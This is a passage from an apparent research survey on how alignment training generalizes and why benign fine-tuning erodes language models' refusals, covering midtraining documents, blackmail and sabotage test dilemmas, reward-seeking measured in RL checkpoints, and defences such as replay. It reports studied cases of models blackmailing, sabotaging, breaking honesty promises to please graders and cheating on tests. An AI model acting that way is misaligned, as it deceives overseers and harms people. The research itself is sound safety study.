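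In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about aligned AIs, another trained on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

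On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still ranked as expected, with those trained on aligned documents best and those trained on misaligned documents worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. This is limited evidence of another early advantage that lasted through later training.

The effect mostly disappeared on tests that looked less like the documents. The aligned and misaligned copies differed clearly on only two of seven chat-based tests. The copy with aligned documents was less willing to blackmail someone, but the copy with misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On agentic tests, where the model uses tools to carry out a task, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly.

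With either kind of document, the model did at least as well on every chat test as it did without documents. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment in any form may make the topic more salient to the model. The post also raises the idea that the documents helped the model learn good behaviour faster from reinforcement learning, which would mean they changed what the later data taught. Scores on most of the chat tests rose during reinforcement learning, but this would support the idea only if the copies with documents improved more than the baseline from the same starting score.

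The negative result also has limits. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, 16 times as many, and spread most of them through pretraining. Mathematics and coding problems also seldom offer a choice between honest and dishonest conduct, so the documents had little to influence. The midtraining documents had a large effect in Baines and colleagues' experiment with the trading ships, where every fine-tuning example involved a decision that either motive could explain.

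### Reasons, documents and stories

A developer can also make the outcome depend less on the starting model by choosing later data that fit fewer of the rules the model could learn. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared several ways of doing this. Their main tests put the model, acting as an agent, in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bad option 22% of the time on average.

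The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 generated examples of similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses under extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values, and left those instructions out of the training data. In these responses, the assistant still made good decisions but also gave its reasons, and training on them lowered the rate to 3%.

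In another kind of training conversation, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The quality of the answers was critical. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

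The advice data also improved the model's results on a broader automated assessment, while the test-like data had little effect on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training data.

One possible explanation is that a bare refusal to blackmail fits too many rules, including "don't take this kind of bait", and fewer rules fit when the model must also give good reasons. But the comparison doesn't show that one stage shapes another, because only the data varied and the starting model was the same each time.

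Another set of experiments did vary an earlier stage. All the base models had SFT on generic conversations, but some first trained on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well. With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the text was about blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues' main explanation is that the stories give the model a head start. They suggest that where safety training leaves a gap, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of AIs, and that the stories improve those expectations. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in the dilemmas when the AI had a name other than Claude.

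They also suggest, more ambitiously, that if the documents give the model a clear picture of Claude's whole character, fine-tuning on a few of its traits might bring out the rest. The same fine-tuning examples would then teach less to a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Testing this takes four models, covering every combination of training on the documents or not and fine-tuning on the traits or not. In the experiment described next, every model fine-tuned on the traits had also been trained on the documents.

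### What later reinforcement learning did to the gains

Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, then put them all through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless behaviour. The first version had only generic SFT. The second was trained on the constitutional documents before the same SFT. The other two were also trained on the documents first, but then had special SFT, one on harmlessness and the other on questions about the model's values.

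Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the post, reports that the more aligned versions kept their lead throughout, both in avoiding bad behaviour and in showing actively good behaviour. The longer post includes the stronger claim that training on the documents "interacts positively with RL", but a lasting lead shows only that the initial advantage survived. The lead would have to grow to show that the documents changed what the models learned from RL.

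The result seems to conflict with OpenAI's, but the later stages were very different. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of behaviour that the documents encouraged, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. The documents also differed: Anthropic's described one named assistant and its values, while OpenAI's were stories about many fictional AIs. A fair comparison would train models on each kind of document, then test each kind of reinforcement learning on both.

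Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less encouraging summary. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Both statements can be true. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like dilemmas generalized poorly, and presented the advice and documents as an improvement. But their evidence for broad generalization comes from a limited set of tests, and Lindsey's remark is a reason not to assume it extends much further. The remark also fits OpenAI's finding that documents had less effect as the tests became less like them.

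### Does reinforcement learning lead to the same place anyway?

Reinforcement learning might favour any strategy that earns a high reward everywhere, regardless of what the model learned in earlier stages. The main candidate is reward-seeking, in which a model predicts what its grader will reward and does that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically, so the training data fit both.

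*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells them apart by fine-tuning two copies of a checkpoint on different synthetic documents. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. If the original model acts only to get the grader's reward, the two copies should behave very differently.

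The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
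| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, where the documents concerned harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks. When neither party was a grader, the models' preferences between the two changed little during the run. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

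Højmark and colleagues designed this as a measurement, but it is also some of the best evidence that an earlier stage can change what the same later data teach. The early and late checkpoints trained on the same documents, which had a far larger effect on the late one. Differences in where the checkpoints started can't explain this, because each effect is measured between two copies of the same checkpoint. The late checkpoint may only have believed the documents more firmly, but that would also be a difference in what it learned from them.

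The same thing could happen with safety training. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model trained on examples of good behaviour may learn only that graders reward good behaviour in such situations. A well-meaning model might learn something broader from the same examples. They cite Schoen and colleagues, who found that training against misbehaviour generalized worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

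However, the o3 experiments followed a single run, so they don't show that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking whatever came before it, or whether safety training or documents about aligned AIs would have slowed the trend. The trend may also not appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect.

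The more general claim rests on theory. Only one kind of task reinforces a task-specific habit, whereas every kind can reinforce reward-seeking. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task. On each kind, it uses a habit specific to that kind 10% of the time and seeks reward 1% of the time, and both earn the same reward. Each habit is reinforced in proportion to 0.10. Reward-seeking is reinforced in proportion to only 0.01 by each kind of task, but this adds up to 1 across all 100, ten times as much as for any one habit.

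*Physics of RL* studies a toy model built on this idea. In the model, lowering the starting probability of reward-seeking helps, but enough extra variety in the training tasks cancels the benefit. The boundary between these two outcomes is roughly a straight line on log-log axes, so undoing each tenfold cut in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, made the argument more formal. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

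A reader commenting on *Physics of RL* points out that a general strategy has the advantage only if what the model learns in one environment transfers to others. In the example above, if no push carried over between kinds of task, reward-seeking would get a push of only 0.01 on each and the habits would win. How much carries over depends on the kernel, so earlier training could affect the outcome by changing the model's features as well as how often it seeks reward when the later stage starts.

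Training on varied tasks should also strengthen honesty if honesty is rewarded in many settings, because it is a general strategy, just as pleasing the grader is. OpenAI has reported broad gains from reinforcement learning on beneficial traits. The danger is greatest where honest work gets less reward than pleasing the grader, since starting with a more honest model then only delays the shift to pleasing the grader.

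Nobody has yet combined these experiments. One could train copies of a base model on different documents about AI behaviour, put them all through the same varied reinforcement learning, and measure each copy's reward-seeking with Højmark and colleagues' method before, during and after the run. If the copies started out equally reward-seeking but the tendency grew faster in some than in others, the documents would have changed what the rewards taught. If all the copies ended up equally reward-seeking, the early stage would have made no lasting difference on that measure.

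## Why later fine-tuning weakens safety training

Developers want safety training to last, but ordinary fine-tuning afterward can undo much of it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models for one pass over harmless data, then tested them on 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the share of answers that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

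| Harmless dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The rise from 5.5% to 31.8% was measured in GPT-3.5 Turbo, though some later papers attribute it to Llama-2-7B. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples removes refusals faster and more completely, but this is less puzzling because it trains the model to do the opposite of what it learned in safety training.

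Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in newer open models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, they fine-tuned two chat models on just 100 Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Their training was harsher than Qi's, with five passes over the data and a higher learning rate, and it also cut Llama's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen's MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, so its rise in unsafe answers is harder to attribute to a general loss of ability.

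The damage varies widely between models. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) rated answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems, the average rose from 1.24 to 3.42 for Qwen3-1.7B but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for Llama-3.2-3B. With LoRA, the Llama average didn't rise. The problem also affects models that take spoken input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports unsafe answer rates as high as 87% after training on harmless recordings selected for their closeness to harmful ones.

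The lack of refusals in Guo's fine-tuning data partly explains the effect, because every example trained the model to start answering. If the features stay fixed, this training also affects any prompt with similar sensitivities, and harmful instructions have much in common with harmless ones. But this doesn't explain why so little data can outweigh so much safety training.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier research. Safety training may affect only the first few words of a reply or a small part of the weights, or the fine-tuning data may resemble the safety data too closely. A few unusual examples may also cause the damage because their gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this last explanation by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. Its unsafe rate still rose to 53% with one selection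 method and 67% with another, compared with 76% for random examples. Conflicting examples therefore make the loss of safety worse but aren't necessary for it.

### Flat regions and a bound on the damage

Chen and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning preserves safety as long as the model stays inside the basin, the flat region where adding random noise to the weights leaves benchmark scores unchanged. In their tests, fine-tuning did more damage than random noise of the same size but less than moving the weights in the worst direction, which they found by training the model to fail.

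How far the weights could move before safety declined depended heavily on the training data. When Qwen2.5-7B's weights moved towards those of its long-context version, which was trained on similar data, safety held up about as well as under random noise. The region where safety stayed flat was narrower in the direction of Alpaca training. It was narrower for training on code with hidden security flaws than for training on secure code, though general knowledge was about equally robust to both.

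Chen and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for every direction, including the worst:

average score after fine-tuning ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

Here σ is the typical size of the noise on each weight, p is the average score of noisy copies of the original model, and d is the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The average on the left is over noisy copies of the fine-tuned model.

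Such a bound exists because the two sets of noisy copies contain mostly the same models when their centres are close together compared with σ. Their average scores therefore can't differ much. A larger basin allows a larger σ, so the same amount of fine-tuning does less damage in the worst case.

Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9 for the safety of Qwen2.5-7B. With these values, the bound guarantees an average safety score of 61% if fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.003, but only 2% if it moves them by 0.01. Their Alpaca runs moved the weights by 0.25 to 3.14, depending on the learning rate. The bound therefore guarantees essentially nothing for real fine-tuning.

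Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much less than the basin's radius. They estimate that radius at about 251, the length of a typical noise vector when billions of weights each change by about 0.003. This comparison is not very reassuring, because random noise is spread over billions of directions, nearly all of which hardly matter, while fine-tuning can put most of its much smaller change into directions that do matter.

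Guo's Qwen result seems to be a counterexample. The training took 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. If Guo and colleagues used Adam or a similar optimizer, as is usual, each step moved a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so no weight would have moved by much more than 0.00125, which is less than half the typical noise. Yet the model, also Qwen2.5-7B, lost most of its refusals.

Because the flat regions appear only with pass-or-fail scores, a model's tendency to refuse could also weaken steadily while its safety score stays at 100%. Chen and colleagues reply that thresholds don't fully explain the flat regions, because within a basin the model often rewords its answers and still gets them right. This is evidence of some real stability, but it doesn't show that the tendency to refuse stays equally strong.

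Chen and colleagues' results suggest that safety training isn't always the weaker stage. In the Llama and Qwen models, it took about as much random noise to destroy refusals as to destroy basic language abilities. In a Mistral model, much less noise destroyed refusals. They propose that pretraining creates a wide basin and later stages create narrower ones near it. However, apart from a small GPT-2 they trained themselves, they examined only finished chat models, so they can't show which stage produced each basin.

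### Curvature that bends a harmless update

Springer and colleagues ask why fine-tuning weakens safety training if only a few directions in weight space matter for safety, since a random update should almost entirely miss them. With d sensitive directions among n weights, an average of d/n of the update's squared length lies along those directions. For 100 directions and a billion weights, that is one part in ten million.

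Their answer is that an update can miss the sensitive directions at first and then bend towards them. Suppose one weight, u, serves the new task and another, v, controls refusals. Safety is best at v = 0, and moving away costs ½λv², where λ is the curvature. Both weights start at 0, and near there the new task has the loss

task loss = −u + cuv

The number c says how strongly the two weights interact in the new task. The gradient on v is cu, which is zero at the start, so the first step moves only u. As u grows, the gradient on v grows too. After a short training time t,

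u ≈ t and v ≈ −ct²/2

safety loss ≈ ½λ(ct²/2)² = λc²t⁴/8

With λ = 100 and c = 1, the safety loss is 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16, so it can look negligible for a while and then rise abruptly.

The general version of this result needs four assumptions:

- The model starts out exactly optimal on the safety data, so there is no slope there and small changes cost almost nothing. (Springer and colleagues say that weaker conditions suffice.)
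- The safety loss is steep in only a few directions.
- The new task's gradient almost misses those directions at first.
- The curvature of the new task's loss then pulls the weights towards them.

The law also applies only to an initial period of unknown length. It can hold without the model's features changing, because part of the relevant curvature is present even in the linear regime.

The experiments leave much of the theory untested. Springer and colleagues estimated the safety curvature from gradients on 100 safe answers and found it concentrated in a few directions. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have curvature in at most 100 directions, so it would look fairly concentrated in any model. The steep decline in curvature across those directions is more informative.

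They also calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model:

overlap = (weight change)ᵀ × safety curvature × (weight change)

With full fine-tuning, this score was generally higher for data containing bad advice or openly harmful answers than for harmless data. It didn't clearly distinguish a set of 100 Alpaca examples chosen to be damaging, and with LoRA it didn't track harm well. The score also grows with the square of the update's size, so a high value may reflect a large update rather than a dangerous direction. Springer and colleagues present the score as a warning available before deployment, but developers can calculate it only after fine-tuning because it requires the actual weight change.

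More importantly, the overlap score measures only where the weights ended up, not how they got there. Springer and colleagues didn't calculate the curvature's pull because that takes too much computing, and they didn't track safety loss over time. So the fourth-power law is still a prediction.

If this account is right, later fine-tuning easily weakens safety training because what the model learns from it depends on a few steep directions. The mechanism does not involve pretraining, and any other skill that depends on such directions would be just as vulnerable, whichever stage taught it.

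### Are there separate safety directions?

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in weight space specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models and didn't find them. If such directions existed, a developer could protect safety by removing them from every later update.

The researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the most important directions of the difference. They did the same with versions trained only on safe replies, to separate safety from instruction following. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions.

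That part had a stronger effect than an equally large part along random directions, but it did so in both kinds of training, making the mathematics models better at mathematics and the harmful models more harmful. The important directions seem to be ones in which any update changes behaviour a lot.

The reverse test used a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data. Removing the important directions from this update reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random directions, but lowered mathematical ability more. The updates from safety training and harmful training did not overlap unusually strongly, and harmful and helpful prompts produced overlapping activation patterns.

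These results make it less plausible that an ordinary task's gradient initially misses the directions that matter for safety, as the curvature account assumes. If safety shares its most powerful directions with ordinary learning, the gradient probably overlaps with them from the start. Safety would then weaken from the first step, even without curvature bending the update, and the loss would grow as t² if the model starts at its optimum. The results don't rule out the account's steep directions, since Ponkshe and colleagues found their directions from weight differences instead of curvature.

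These findings also suggest that safety training uses the same directions as other learning, rather than forming a separate, fragile layer. Later training can therefore disturb it without changing anything specific to safety.

### When late layers stop acting on a refusal signal

Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests internally, but its late layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They call this a failure of routing.

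Their first evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that reads the model's state after each layer as if it were the last one. At the point where the model is about to write its first word, they compared two scores:

margin = highest score of a refusal word − highest score of a compliance word

In a Llama model with extra safety training, the refusal score exceeded the compliance score in the layers near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the refusal score never exceeded it.

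This shows that a refusal signal survives, but not that the model still recognises harm. The researchers would also need to show that the signal is weaker on harmless prompts, because a signal that rises for every prompt carries no information about harm.

They then copied activations between the two models. Putting the safe model's state after the last layer into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin. This is weak evidence that the last layer caused the failure, because nearly any pair of models would give a similar result. Only a rescaling and the conversion into word scores come after the last layer, so copying the state there nearly copies the safe model's answer.

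The weaker effect of copying earlier states is more informative, because it suggests that the fine-tuned late layers can still turn a safe internal state into compliance. But those layers also use the states at the rest of the prompt, which the researchers left unchanged, so the cause could still lie in earlier layers.

Guo and colleagues also found that refusals were easy to restore, a third sign of routing failure. After training on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to 0%, and after training on 5,000, 50 were enough. In a model that had trained on 10,000 refusals, just starting the reply with "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%.

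Fast recovery fits the routing account, but it has other possible explanations. A reply that starts with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal even in a model with no safety training. Ten refusals might also teach the model to refuse far too often. The researchers checked general knowledge after recovery but did not report testing whether the model refused harmless requests. Giving the same ten examples to a model without earlier safety training would show how much of the recovery depends on that training.

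Guo's curvature measurements partly conflict with Springer's account. Both groups found that the curvature is concentrated in a few directions, but in Guo's models safety training made those directions flatter. It lowered the curvature on refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers, and harmless fine-tuning then raised it 11-fold in part of the last layer.

Some of this change may reflect only smaller prediction errors. The gradient on a refusal grows with the gap between the model's prediction and the target, and this measure of curvature grows with the square of the gradient. If safety training makes the gap ten times smaller, the measured curvature falls about 100-fold even if the model's features stay the same. But smaller errors can't easily explain why curvature rose in the last layer while it fell in middle layers, so the location of the change may still be meaningful.

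This account implies more clearly than the others that safety training is a weak stage. It holds that the model learns what is harmful in pretraining, and that safety training adds only a thin connection from that knowledge to refusal. Later fine-tuning breaks the connection but leaves the knowledge in place.

### Springing back towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives pretraining a larger role in its explanation. It proposes that language models are elastic, so a small amount of later training moves an aligned model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

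Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. Text that the model predicts well needs fewer bits to store, so a low loss means good compression. Take a large dataset D1 for pretraining, a small one D2 for alignment, and a still smaller one D3 for later fine-tuning. Under certain assumptions about how the data are distributed, they prove that as D3 grows,

rate of loss on D2 ≈ (size of D1 / size of D2) × rate of loss on D1

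Loss here means that the model compresses the data less well, and the equation holds up to a constant factor. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more under the same force.

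The theorem describes one model trained on all three datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. This is a serious gap for a model trained in stages. When D3 comes last, the trillions of pretraining tokens no longer contribute to the gradient, so they don't counterbalance D3.

Ji and colleagues also ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they saved checkpoints during SFT and trained each on answers written by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159, compared with 0.202 for the reverse. They take this as a sign that models resist moving away from pretraining. But the earlier checkpoint's answers may simply be easier to predict, which would lower the loss even without such resistance.

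In the second experiment, models learned from 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies or positive film reviews, and then from up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more examples in the first stage lost the behaviour they had learned there faster, before the loss levelled off. This effect was stronger in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining.

The later data directly taught the opposite behaviour, so this doesn't explain why harmless data weakens safety. Huang and colleagues' rebound force can also produce such a fast initial loss without any pull towards the pretrained model.

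Guo's experiments are closer to the practical case. They gave some models extra safety training before the same 100 Alpaca examples, with these unsafe rates:

| Extra safety training | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 0% | 72.4% |
| 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 0% | 67.5% |

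The models with 256 extra examples started safer than the originals but finished less safe, as elasticity might suggest. However, increasing the number of extra examples from 256 to 10,000 reduced the final damage in both families. If deeper alignment always rebounded faster, we would expect more damage. With only two seeds per result, the smaller differences may be noise.

A chat model that becomes unsafe after fine-tuning also may not have returned to its pretrained behavior. A pretrained model often continues a request as text instead of answering it. Qi and colleagues' fine-tuned models gave high-quality answers to harmful requests, so they could still follow instructions and had mainly lost their refusals.

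### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The accounts conflict on which models are most at risk. Chen and colleagues found wider basins in larger models and saw the basin widen as their small GPT-2 was pretrained, so they expect size and longer pretraining to protect earlier abilities. Ji and colleagues found that size and longer pretraining both made the rebound stronger. There is also evidence that overtrained models are more sensitive to any change in their weights, which suggests that longer pretraining makes models more fragile. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same harmless fine-tuning to chat models of several sizes and pretraining lengths that start out equally likely to refuse.

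One could test the fourth-power law by saving a checkpoint after every early step and measuring how far the model's probabilities on harmful prompts have moved from their starting values, usually with KL divergence. KL divergence starts at zero with zero slope, even if safety training was imperfect. Growth proportional to t² would mean that fine-tuning disturbs safety directly, while growth proportional to t⁴ would support the curvature account. Time, t, should be the sum of the learning rates so far, because many runs start with a low rate and raise it gradually.

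The routing account needs a test that exchanges weights instead of activations. Zhou's method of joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of another would work. If the failure is in the late layers, joining the fine-tuned model's early layers to the safe model's late layers should restore most refusals, and the opposite combination should stay unsafe.

Elasticity predicts that a model drifts back towards pretraining when fine-tuned on nearly any new data. If the model instead learns to comply, examples of answered requests should weaken safety training much more than ordinary text with the same number of tokens and the same size of weight change. Another test is whether the model's answers to harmful prompts become more like the base model's, or only less like refusals.

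None of these tests fully settles whether safety training fades because it is weak or because pretraining is strong. To find out, researchers could teach copies of a base model different habits, with equally long and equally varied training. Some habits would agree with what pretraining taught, some would oppose it, and some would be arbitrary, such as refusing to discuss gardening. All the copies would then get the same harmless fine-tuning. If every habit faded equally fast, short late stages of training would be weak in general. If only the habits that opposed pretraining faded, the influence of pretraining would be the better explanation.

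Guo and colleagues compared how well refusal and science question answering survive later fine-tuning, but much of the comparison is uninformative because the models could already answer the science questions before the training meant to teach them. Qwen did learn from a set of news articles, on which its score rose from 32.1 to 39.4. After 100 Alpaca examples its score was still 37.9, so about four fifths of the gain remained. This suggests that not everything learned late in training is as fragile as refusal. However, Alpaca trains the model to answer requests, which directly counteracts refusal but not what the model learned from the news.

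Huang and colleagues' experiments are some evidence against a special tendency towards safe or unsafe behaviour, since a short stage of opposite training undid both equally well. Lu and colleagues found that safety text at the end of pretraining protected refusals taught later, which is harder to explain under either view. Their finding suggests that the strength of a safety stage depends partly on the model it starts from, not only on its own data or the amount of pretraining.

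## When safety training survives later training, and what can be done to make it last

The gains from safety training sometimes largely survive later training. In the clearest case, Plaut (2026) trained four open models to act safely and then to be helpful, and on average 84% of the safety gain remained (*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*).

### Training agents for safety, then for helpfulness

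The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and worked as agents on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. For example, one asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a drug without giving the new dose. A safe agent asks for the dose instead of guessing and changing the record. An evaluator model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

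Plaut expected helpfulness training to erode the models' existing safety, but there was little to erode, because they usually acted at the first opportunity. So Plaut gave them safety training first. Both stages used DPO on pairs of attempts at the same task. The first stage preferred the safer attempt and the second the more helpful one. To measure what remained, Plaut calculated

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

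Here S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help is the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Suppose the scores are 2.4, 0.9 and 2.16. Then

persistence = (2.16 − 0.9) / (2.4 − 0.9) = 1.26 / 1.5 = 0.84

The result would be 1 if the helpfulness stage had no effect on safety, and 0 if it left the model as unsafe as one that never had the safety stage.

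This measure gives a slightly higher figure than the share of the original gain that remains. Suppose the model in the example scored 1.4 before any of this training. Safety training then raised its score by 1.0, and 0.76 of that gain remains. Plaut avoided using the original score as a baseline because it reflects choices by the models' developers.

The persistence of the safety gain after later helpfulness training ranged from 0.64 to 1.05 across models and settings, though values above 1 are probably noise. When the order was reversed, almost none of the helpfulness gain survived safety training, with persistence averaging 0.11 and 0.04 at the two DPO settings.

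DPO might explain some of this, because it penalises moving away from a reference model, and the reference for the second stage was the safety-trained model. Plaut replies that the first stage had an equally strong penalty for moving away from the original model and still changed behaviour far more. Halving the penalty in both stages left the average at 84%. The penalty may still contribute, and a second stage of plain SFT on helpful attempts would show how much. Plaut also used LoRA throughout, so each stage could change the weights only in a limited set of directions. Allowing four times as many directions made little difference, but Plaut didn't have enough memory to try full fine-tuning.

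The helpfulness training may also just have been weak, which would explain both the high persistence of safety and the low persistence of helpfulness. Plaut doubts this but hasn't ruled it out.

Another possible reason is that safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated in the attempts used for training, so preferring the more helpful attempt didn't systematically mean preferring the riskier one. In everyday instruction data like Alpaca, by contrast, every example trains the model to comply.

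Among the trained models, however, safety and helpfulness traded off. Changes in the two scores lay close to a downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77), so the models that stayed safe also stayed less helpful. Training on both goals at once only produced another point on the line, even though the data included attempts that did well on both, for example by looking up missing information before acting. So the 84% doesn't mean that a developer can add helpfulness afterwards and keep the safety without a trade-off.

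### Rewarding good traits before harmful fine-tuning

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning can make good behaviour harder to remove. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. This model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit than a model trained with the same amount of computing on only the usual data. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations brought no significant improvement on the ten tests they checked, so the gains came from rewarding those traits rather than from the conversations themselves.

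They then used bad medical advice to fine-tune both the model and a comparison model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Test | No reinforcement learning | Beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
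| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

On HealthBench, the two models picked up the bad medical behaviour to a similar degree, but bad behaviour spread much less to other subjects in the model with beneficial-trait training. If that training caused the difference, an earlier stage changed how the model generalized from the same later data.

The comparison can't establish the cause because the other model had no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long reinforcement learning run might make a model harder to change. Their other tests already included the right control, a model with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, so repeating this experiment with that model should be straightforward.

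Persistence isn't good in itself, since unwanted behaviours that researchers planted in models have also survived safety training.

### Who has to act

A developer's options depend on who controls the later training. *SafeAnchor* (2026) sorts protections into those applied during safety training, during later fine-tuning, and after it. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can use all three. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can train them without the last two kinds of protection, leaving only those the developer built in before release.

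### Replay, penalties and merging

The simplest protection is to keep some of the safety data and train on it again during the later stage. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared this with other methods from continual learning. They safety-trained the Llama-2-7B base model on 10,000 examples, half of them harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics, coding or the sentiment of film reviews.

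- Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores safety prompts together with the safe model's raw output scores. During later training, it penalises the squared difference between the current scores and the stored ones.
- Refresh Learning also replays stored safety examples, but adds a brief unlearning step before each update so that the model doesn't memorise them too rigidly.
- A-GEM uses stored examples to check each gradient step. If the step would raise the loss on them, A-GEM removes the part that conflicts.
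- Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the safety data.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) needs no safety data. On the new training data, it keeps the model's last internal state close to the safe model's.
- MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it compares the change from the base model to the safe model with the change from the base model to the final one, and keeps a scaled version of the larger.

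A-GEM's correction is easy to calculate. Write g for the new task's gradient and s for the gradient on the safety examples. If g · s is negative, A-GEM replaces g with

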